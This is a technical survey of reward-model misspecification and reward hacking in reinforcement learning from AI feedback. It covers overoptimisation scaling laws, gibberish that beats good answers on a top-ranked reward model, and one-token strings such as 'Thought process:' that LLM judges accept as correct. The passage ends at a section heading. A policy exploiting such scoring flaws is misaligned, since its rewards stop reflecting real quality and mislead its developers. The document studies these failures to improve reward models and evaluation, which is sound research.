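# Reward model misspecification and degenerate optima in reinforcement learning from AI feedback

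## How AI feedback becomes a reward, and why its maximum can be a bad answer

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on the judgements of another model instead of those of human raters. Developers convert the judgements into a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers receive higher rewards. The model being trained is called the *policy* because mathematically it is a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. RLAIF is cheap, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found that it performed about as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on summarisation and on helpful and harmless dialogue. Its weakness is that the reward only approximates what the developers want, so some useless answers can score extremely well.

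*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which introduced RLAIF, reports a mild example. It describes an assistant that the AI company Anthropic trained to avoid harm without human labels for harmfulness. When over-trained, the assistant could be too harsh in answering harmful prompts, or it added comforting boilerplate, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to them. In one sample reply to a question about whether white people are superior to other races, it flatly rejects the idea, calls racism deeply unjust, and then assures the questioner of their worth and offers to listen.

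Nothing in that reply is dangerous, and a rater might well prefer it to a colder one, but the model offers this comfort in response to almost any prompt. Bai and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They give only a qualitative account of the failure and the fixes they tried.

### From a judgement to a score

Constitutional AI first sampled two responses to each of 182,831 prompts written to provoke harmful answers, some by crowdworkers and most by a model. A separate feedback model then received the prompt, the two responses labelled A and B, and one of 16 written principles chosen at random. One principle was to choose the answer that sounds more like a wise and friendly person. The feedback model's probabilities for "A" and "B" became the label for that pair. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons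 on helpfulness, so the final reward drew on both AI and human feedback.

Comparisons are not yet a reward. To get one, developers fit a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt and a single response and outputs a number r. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also use. With its noise parameter set to one, it reads:

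P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the observed winner:

loss = log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores. It falls to 0.05 when the preferred answer scores 3 points higher and rises to 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. If the label only records which answer is preferred, the loss keeps falling as that answer's lead grows, so a single comparison puts no limit on the gap.

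With soft labels, the loss is lowest at a finite reward gap between answers A and B. If the feedback model gives A a probability q of being better, that gap is log(q/(1 − q)), which is 1.39 for q = 80% and 0.41 for q = 60%. This probably explains part of what Bai and colleagues found when their feedback model reasoned step by step before answering. Its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them learned more extreme responses. Clamping the labels to between 40% and 60% worked better.

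The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF in statistical terms: it replaces the probability that a human prefers one response with the probability that an AI does. The rest of the pipeline is unchanged, and any bias in the AI's preferences passes directly into it. Developers can also skip the reward model and have an *LLM judge*, a language model with grading instructions, score each response during training. Lee and colleagues call this direct-RLAIF, and in their experiments it did better than the version with a fitted reward model. In both versions, training maximises a number called the *proxy reward*.

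The simplest way to raise it is *best-of-n*: sample n responses, keep the one with the highest score, and leave the policy's weights alone. Reinforcement learning changes the weights. A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper alternative to the older proximal policy optimisation (PPO), because it needs no second network to estimate how good a typical response would be. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares them with each other. In the form given in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), each response gets an advantage:

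advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

The algorithm then makes the words in responses with positive advantages more likely and the words in responses with negative advantages less likely. It limits how much credit one update can give for a change in probability.

*Misspecification* is a systematic difference between what a reward model or judge scores highly and what its designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a proxy reward as misspecified if it fails to rank responses as the true objective would. A *degenerate optimum* is a response, or a whole policy, that scores at or near the top of the proxy reward but is worthless or harmful by the intended standard. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy gains proxy reward by exploiting misspecification, so that the proxy reward rises while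 real quality stalls or falls. It doesn't require intent, because an algorithm that reinforces whatever scores well will also reinforce responses that score well because of a scoring error.

### Where the comparisons run out

A reward model can rank ordinary answers well and still give its highest score to a terrible one, because the loss above is an average over only the comparisons in the training set. If a kind of response never appears in those comparisons, scoring it too high doesn't increase the loss. The network still outputs a score for such a response, and that score depends on how patterns learned from the training comparisons happen to extend to it.

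Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give answer length as an example of this. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. In other experiments, they had seen policies produce very long answers where short ones would have been preferable.

Bai and colleagues had a partial safeguard because they used the same model to generate the comparison pairs and to start reinforcement learning. The reward model was therefore trained on responses like the policy's own, but, as they note, only like those from the early phases of training. After that, the policy shifts towards responses with high scores, including any that the reward model overestimates. The same mismatch affects tests of reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points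 out that benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed set of response pairs, while training applies the reward model only to the current policy's responses. If the two differ substantially, the measured accuracy can be misleading.

### A toy example

Suppose the true quality of a policy's ordinary answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores each of these answers exactly right. One answer in 10,000 is worthless, with a true quality of −5, but the reward model scores it 10.

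A random pair of answers includes a worthless one with probability 1 − 0.9999², about 0.02%. The reward model orders all other pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is about 99.98%. In a held-out test of 10,000 comparisons, it would make about two errors, which most developers would probably dismiss as label noise.

Best-of-n picks a worthless answer whenever the sample contains one, because the worthless answer scores 10 and an ordinary answer almost never does. A sample of n answers contains a worthless one with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

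| n | Chance of picking a worthless answer | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.16% | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| 400 | 3.9% | 3.24 | 2.66 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.88 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 7.74 | −1.74 |

At n = 16 the flaw is hard to notice. True quality peaks near n = 400, and by about n = 5,500 the selected answer is on average worse than the policy's first answer. The proxy reward rises throughout, so a developer watching only that column would think the answers were steadily improving.

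Reinforcement learning can produce the same result with small groups, because its updates accumulate. In a batch of 1,000 groups of 16 responses, one or two groups would contain a worthless answer. Suppose that answer scores 10, while the other 15 in its group have a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1. The worthless answer then gets a GRPO advantage of about 3.6, roughly double what the best answer in a normal group receives. It also inflates the standard deviation, so the best ordinary answer in its group gets only about 0.4. Each such update makes worthless answers slightly more common in later batches. Without a penalty on drift from the starting policy, the process tends towards a policy that produces only worthless answers, with a proxy reward of 10 and a true quality of −5. The penalty can prevent this if it is strong enough.

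### What counts as hacking

In the toy example, quality starts to fall at about n = 400 while the proxy keeps rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a turning point the hacking threshold. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a policy is reward hacking only if its true reward falls below that of the policy it started from. By that definition, hacking in the toy example doesn't begin until about n = 5,500. The difference matters when reading experiments, because a policy can be well past its peak quality and still be better than the starting policy.

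In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when optimising a proxy could make things worse. They call two reward functions *hackable* over a set of policies if switching from one policy to another can raise expected reward under one function and lower it under the other. In their example, a cleaning robot's owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the two reward functions are hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the robot's reward but gives the owner one clean room instead of two. If the robot earns reward for both the attic and the bedroom, no switch raises its reward while leaving the owner worse off.

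That holds as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, but it can fail if the robot randomises. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and a true value of 1.5. Switching to the attic alone raises the proxy to 1 and cuts the true value to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all randomised policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The proof relies on expected reward being linear in how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there.

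Language models sample their responses, so the result applies to them directly. It shows that even perfect pairwise accuracy would not be enough. Suppose three responses have true qualities of 0, 1 and 10 and proxy scores of 0, 9 and 10, so the proxy ranks them correctly. A policy that splits evenly between the worst and the best responses has a mean of 5 on both measures. A policy that always gives the middle response has a proxy reward of 9 but a true quality of 1.

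Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is very strict. It counts a harmful switch between policies even if no training run would ever make it, so a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked in practice. Their proofs also cover only finite environments. Still, their results mean that developers can't rely on simplifying a reward and then optimising it without limit. They conclude that developers must restrict either the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

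### A stronger scorer in place of the truth

Measuring how much optimisation is too much is expensive with human labellers, because it requires fresh labels at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the *gold* scorer and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised policies against a proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and used the gold scorer to measure how quality changed.

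The gold scorer is usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this size gap imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for the reward model to capture fully.

To measure how far optimisation had gone, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimised policy from the initial one. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much likelier they have become. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 at n = 16 and 8.2 at n = 10,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score followed these curves:

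best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Gao and colleagues fitted α and β separately for the two methods. Each curve rises, peaks and falls. Differentiating the formulas puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), with all the gain gone at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with the gain gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

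Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score declined later, and more training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to the reward worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though this may depend on the training settings used.

Their explanation for the fall in quality is the same as in the toy example. If a proxy were the truth plus well-behaved random noise, selecting on it would partly select for noise, but quality would keep rising with the proxy score. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The toy curve is much more abrupt than theirs, though. It peaks at d ≈ 2.2 and loses its whole gain by d ≈ 2.8, whereas the fitted form would not lose it until 4.5. A plausible reason for the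 difference is that a real reward model has many errors of differing rarity and severity, which optimisation reaches at different times.

### What has changed since 2022

These curves describe GPT-3-series models on one set of prompts and are now mainly of historical interest, but the general pattern has held up well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two related methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds the same rise and fall in standard best-of-n.

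A rise followed by a fall is one of four possible patterns that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists. The others are steady improvement, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. In the toy example, changing the worthless answers' score from 10 to −10 would turn the rise and fall into steady improvement.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data, but Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. They prove, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the gain achievable with M comparisons and a KL divergence of K grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Letting the policy drift to a KL divergence well above log M therefore brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Adding data also helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases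 the square root of log M by only 40%.

They tested the dependence on M over that range, with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variance. For the smallest proxy, though, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the square root is less certain than the slow dependence on M.

Retraining the reward model during the process helps, as Gao and colleagues predicted, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds in the simulations reported in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025).

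A more accurate reward model can train a worse policy. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal validation loss were equally robust to optimisation. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trains. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that the more accurate judge often trained the worse policy. They trained LLM judges of creative writing in two versions, one that reasons before its verdict and one that gives only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with a gold judge more often at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained on the verdict-only judge's preferences reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. Within a single training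 run, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3%.

This does not show that reasoning harms a judge, because Raychev and colleagues also trained the two versions differently. Policy size may also matter more than it seemed in 2022, when Gao and colleagues compared two sizes and saw the gold score peak at almost the same KL divergence for both. Under the reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around training step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the smaller policies were still near their best when the recorded run ended.

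All of these results use the gold scorer's judgments as the measure of what is good. Gao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their own design, because it leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people actually want. That gap could be considerable in the creative-writing study. The gold judge was itself a verdict-only model from the same family as the judges under test, and it matched the ordering of stories by Reddit votes 79% of the time. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of outputs from the two kinds of policy, it chose the output of the policy trained with the verdict-only judge 42 times, or about half. In one of the settings where the gold judge had favored that kind of policy, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line.

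## Gibberish that outscored good answers on a top-ranked reward model

The answers that fooled those judges were readable. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked for high-scoring text that no reader would mistake for an answer. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available reward model with 8 billion parameters that ranked first in the published results of RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

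### The search and its results

Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy solely to raise its score from the Skywork model. They applied no KL penalty, and nothing in the objective favoured making sense. Because a language model mostly explores fluent text by default, they also added a fixed mapping that swapped the policy's tokens (words or pieces of words) for other tokens before the reward model scored them. An ordinary sentence from the policy therefore reached the reward model as nonsense.

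They tried two mappings, called A and B here, and tested each trained policy on 100 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. GPT-5's answers to the same prompts served as a reference.

| Text | Mean score | Responses that beat the GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Trained policy, mapping A | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Trained policy, mapping B | +43.78 | 100% |

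One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The trained policy under mapping B responded with a jumble of repeated programming terms, punctuation and fragments of several languages. This response scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

The gibberish's average lead under mapping B is 26.3 points. Taken literally, the Bradley–Terry formula converts that lead into odds of about 260 billion to one that a rater would prefer the gibberish.

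A second Skywork reward model, built on Qwen3-8B instead of Llama, had the same weakness. GPT-5's answers averaged +8.12 on it, while the trained policies averaged +16.86 and +14.81. They beat the reference in 97.9% and 92.9% of responses.

### Why the random tokens matter

None of the random-token responses outscored its reference, even though random tokens are as unfamiliar as text can be. The results therefore can't be explained by the Skywork model scoring all unfamiliar input highly.

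The mapping alone doesn't explain the scores either. Before training, responses under mapping B averaged −18.15, well below random tokens, and only 9 of 800 beat the reference. Training then raised the mean by about 62 points. The high scores therefore come from particular patterns that are rare even among nonsense strings, and it took optimisation to find them. The control is too small to measure how rare they are, since a few hundred random samples would almost certainly miss a pattern that occurs once in a million strings.

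Zhang and colleagues also cut the mapping A responses short at various points and scored what was left. The mean score stayed below GPT-5's for fragments up to seven-eighths of the full length. Restoring the last eighth raised the mean from about 7 to over 30. This jump is less surprising given that training rewarded only complete responses, not fragments.

### Would ordinary training get there?

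The study doesn't show that an ordinary training run would end in gibberish. An ordinary run starts from a policy that writes fluent text and applies no mapping to its output. Such a policy would almost never produce one of these strings.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason why this should help. In their simplified model of training, a response's direct effect on its own probability is proportional to its current probability multiplied by its advantage, so the probability of a very rare response barely changes. They prove that if a reward model errs only on responses that are improbable enough at the start, training on it produces nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. The permitted starting probability shrinks exponentially with the length of the run, so the result is much less reassuring about long runs than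 short ones. The proof also assumes a single prompt and exact gradients.

The worthless answers in the earlier toy example, by contrast, were common enough to turn up in most large batches.

A KL penalty would make gibberish even harder to reach. Suppose the starting policy gives each token of a nonsense string a probability of one in a million. For a policy that always writes that string, each token adds 13.8 to the KL divergence. If the penalty subtracts 0.05 points of reward per unit of divergence, about 38 tokens are enough to cancel the 26.3-point lead, and the responses in the study were about 2,000 tokens long. Repetition would reduce the penalty, since language models assign high probability to repeated phrases, but the first appearance of each phrase would still incur a large penalty.

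Ordinary training has produced broken text before, though. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recalls that researchers once trained text generators on metrics that counted the words an output shared with a reference text. Some of those systems learned to write non-fluent text that scored well. Metrics based on meaning reduced the problem. The older flaw was probably easier to reach in training because a fluent system only had to pile up relevant words and neglect grammar, a small change from its ordinary output.

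An error's distance from what the policy already writes may therefore matter more than its size. By that standard, attacks that use readable text, covered in a later section, are a more realistic threat to a training run. The gibberish is better evidence about the reward model itself. It shows that the score stops measuring quality somewhere outside the range of ordinary answers, with no sign that this has happened.

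### Scoring every one-word answer

Very short replies are few enough for a computer to score them all, so there is no need to search. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten open-source reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine were in the top twenty of the original RewardBench leaderboard, and the tenth was the best model of its size. The study scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

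The models' scores differed greatly, even between models from the same developer. One developer's Gemma-based model put "LOVE" and "felicity" at the top, along with "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Its Llama-based model put "freedom" at the top. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also put some ordinary names for minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appeared mainly in rejected answers in the training data.

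The comparison between the models and people used more than 7,000 items from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two reward models was 0.55, which means that, ignoring ties, they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. The average correlation with the human ranking was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while one chose "Sports bra" and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, so the disagreement between the models is stronger evidence than their disagreement with human opinion.

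Some of the differences seem to come from the language models that the reward models were built on. Reward models with similar leaderboard positions tended to rank tokens similarly, and slightly more so if they shared a base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tracks the highest-scoring tokens during training. In a Gemma-based reward model, "sonder" ranked first after 1,000 steps and was still in the top five at the last checkpoint, after 9,578 steps. In a Llama-based one, "imagination" stayed in the top five, but "groot" ranked first at the end.

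Most of the ten models also gave common words higher scores than rare ones. On the prompt about the "greatest" thing, eight models did this, and five still did after Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was. A preference for common words has little to do with helpfulness or harmlessness, and they suggest that it carries over from the base model.

They didn't test whether any of these quirks carry over to a trained policy. We also can't infer much about long replies from a complete survey of one-token replies. For example, the Llama-based model above ranked code fragments among the worst replies, but a different Llama-based model gave long strings full of programming terms some of the highest scores that Zhang and colleagues obtained.

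Christian and colleagues tried a gradient-based search for longer replies on the small Gemma-based model. For a prompt asking for the best thing ever, the model gave a score of 9.68 to an ungrammatical reply praising authentic love and beautiful imperfections. Its top one-word answer to the original prompt had scored 4.56. The longer reply was odd but still related to the question.

### What RewardBench 2 tests

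The gibberish raises the question of how much a reward model's first place on a benchmark shows about its quality. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. For most prompts, a reward model scores four answers and earns credit if the one right answer scores highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

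| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | Skywork model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, some of them deliberate | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | An incorrect result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply or refuse when they shouldn't | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | They stray from the question | 98.4 |
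| Ties | 102 | They are wrong where several other answers are right | 81.2 |

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, which is 84.1 for the Skywork model. The Ties domain is scored differently from the others. When a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both far above a wrong answer. The Ties score therefore measures whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

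The answers come from 20 language models or from human writers, so even the wrong ones are usually fluent. A reward model could therefore get every item right and still have the peaks that Zhang and colleagues found. The Skywork model's best domain was Focus, which tests whether a model rejects answers that stray from the question. It did so 98.4% of the time, yet it scored an incoherent string above a relevant story.

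### What a high score predicts

Benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model chooses answers in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. A model's RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices. But choosing among 16 samples is mild optimisation, and it was too little to expose the flaw in the toy example.

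The link was much weaker when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies with similar averages, around the 60.3 that a comparable policy had reached with DPO. Some reward models with top benchmark scores did far worse. These had a different base model from the policy's or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a prerequisite for good training but "not sufficient". Their results may still overstate how well the reward models work, because they report each policy's best checkpoint, which hides any later decline.

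Other groups had similar trouble with the original RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores correlated with worse training results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that the scores tracked quality overall, but that a model's vulnerability to reward hacking had a greater effect on how well training went.

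In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used each of two LLM judges to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The judges had nearly equal scores on RewardBench 2, 87.9 for Qwen3-14B and 88.5 for RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

They attribute this to RRM-32B often reaching the right verdict for a bad reason. In their example, someone's presentation has gone badly, and a judge correctly prefers the kind reply, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write bullet points instead of being kind. On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B's reasons did not match the reference reasons in 36.7% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B.

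Lai and colleagues then trained new judges, rewarding a correct verdict only when the judge's reasons also matched the reference reasons. The 14-billion-parameter judge had a mismatch rate of 14.6%, about half the 29.0% of a judge trained on verdicts alone. Policies trained with the new judges also did better. The explanation is plausible, but the collapse involves only one pair of judges. In addition, the same model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and decided which reasons matched them.

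### Building a test that predicts overoptimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked which kinds of test would have given better warning. They worked mainly with mathematics, where an answer checker can stand in for the truth. For each of 14 public reward models, they ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 samples per problem and fitted two curves of the form that Gao and colleagues had used. One curve, f, shows true accuracy as optimisation increases, and the other, g, shows the reward model's own score. Their measure of overoptimisation is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true one:

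γ = ∫|f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫f(x) dx

Here x is the square root of the KL divergence. A γ near zero means that the reward model's score rises and falls with real accuracy. Across the 14 models, γ predicted the results of PPO well, with an r² above 0.7 (r² is the share of the variation that a straight-line fit explains). But measuring it takes over 500,000 sampled answers per reward model. Kim and colleagues therefore tried 16 cheaper designs, all of which check whether a reward model scores right solutions above wrong ones, and compared the results with γ. These are some of their figures for one of the two policies they used:

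| Right solutions | Wrong solutions | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three restyled versions of one GPT-4o error | 0.21 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
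| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The original RewardBench used the design in the top row for maths, and it predicted almost nothing. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could pass by preferring short answers. The best designs removed such giveaways and drew their wrong answers from many different models. RewardBench 2, which appeared a month later, follows much the same principles.

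Kim and colleagues also found that the designs that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting PPO results. One had an r² of nearly 0.9 with γ but 0.74 with PPO, while another reached 0.83 with PPO. They compare this to Goodhart's law and advise against designing a benchmark solely to match γ. With only 14 reward models, the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be chance, but the gap between 0.03 and 0.94 in the main result is far too large to be explained that way.

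They then tried one of their designs on code and safety with nine reward models. The design predicted best-of-16 results better than existing benchmarks did, but the r² for safety was not significant. They attribute the safety result to noise from the language model that judged the responses.

### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

A reward model can also train a policy poorly without having any false peaks. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that policy-gradient training, which includes PPO and GRPO, is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the policy's usual responses. The *reward variance* measures how much these scores differ, and equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled from the policy.

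Suppose a policy usually gives one of three responses, which are bad, fair and good. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, so it ranks them perfectly but barely distinguishes them. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.9. It ranks one of the three pairs wrong, but it pushes the policy firmly away from the bad response.

The paper's first theorem gives a lower bound on the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound scales as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes it ten times larger. A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves true quality arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. Multiplying the slow model's scores by a constant would not make it faster in this comparison, because the paper puts all reward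 models on a common scale. A model can still have low variance on that scale if its scores differ widely only for responses that the policy rarely gives.

The experiments trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a strong reward model standing in for the true reward. One tested reward model was 100% accurate because it kept the true ranking, but its scores were closer together. It improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. Its reward variance was 0.11, while theirs ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one imperfect model even worked better than training on the true reward, whose variance was 0.26. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse through reward hacking.

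After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because it is due in large part to the deliberately flattened model. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These experiments used RLOO, a simpler relative of GRPO. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which should weaken the effect of reward variance but would also magnify noise when the scores are nearly equal.

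Accuracy matters more in best-of-n, where only the ranking counts and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This probably explains part of the difference Malik and colleagues saw between best-of-n and PPO.

The experiments also suggest why an unrelated reward model might fail in PPO. The reward model trained only on other models' responses was the most accurate of the trained models on such responses, at 76%, but the least accurate on the policy's own, at 59%. Reward models with that profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. In experiments that paired four public reward models with several starting policies, the reward model that produced the most improvement varied by policy.

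Shang and colleagues later showed that some scoring errors can speed up learning. If a policy is much more likely to produce a mediocre response than an excellent one, training can settle on the mediocre one for a long time. Scoring that response too low helps the policy move on. They used this theory to design versions of ranking accuracy that account for how much each mistake would harm training. These usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. But under the theory, errors on very improbable responses are harmless, so a measure based on it would give little weight to the gibberish.

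## Single symbols accepted as correct answers

A scoring error can spoil training only if the policy comes across it, and some errors can be triggered by a single symbol or a few ordinary words. These errors occur in judges with a seemingly easy task. The judge, often called a verifier, receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and decides whether the response's final answer matches the reference. Developers use such judges because programs that match answers by fixed rules reject many correct ones, such as "45°" where the reference is π/4.

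*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because of these errors. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 fresh questions, 94% of the trained policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:", and almost all the rest were similar openers with nothing after them. The judge accepted about 90% of these outputs as correct.

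The run's small KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse. This is less surprising than it would be for gibberish, because "Thought process:" is a natural way to begin an answer and the policy only had to learn to stop there.

Zhao and colleagues then tried ten strings as complete answers to five sets of maths and general-reasoning questions. The strings were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The table gives each judge's false-positive rate, which is the share of these answers it accepted as correct.

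| Judge | Average | Worst string and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The averages hide large differences between strings. General-Verifier, a model fine-tuned to check answers, accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of problems from the AIME mathematics competition but accepted a full stop on none.

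In the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters had higher false-positive rates than those with 7 and 14 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge solves the problem itself and then compares the reference with its own solution instead of the response. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 88% to zero on primary-school arithmetic, but only from 62% to 50% on one of the general-reasoning sets. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably lower the rate, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 88% on the arithmetic questions.

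### Training a judge on unfinished answers

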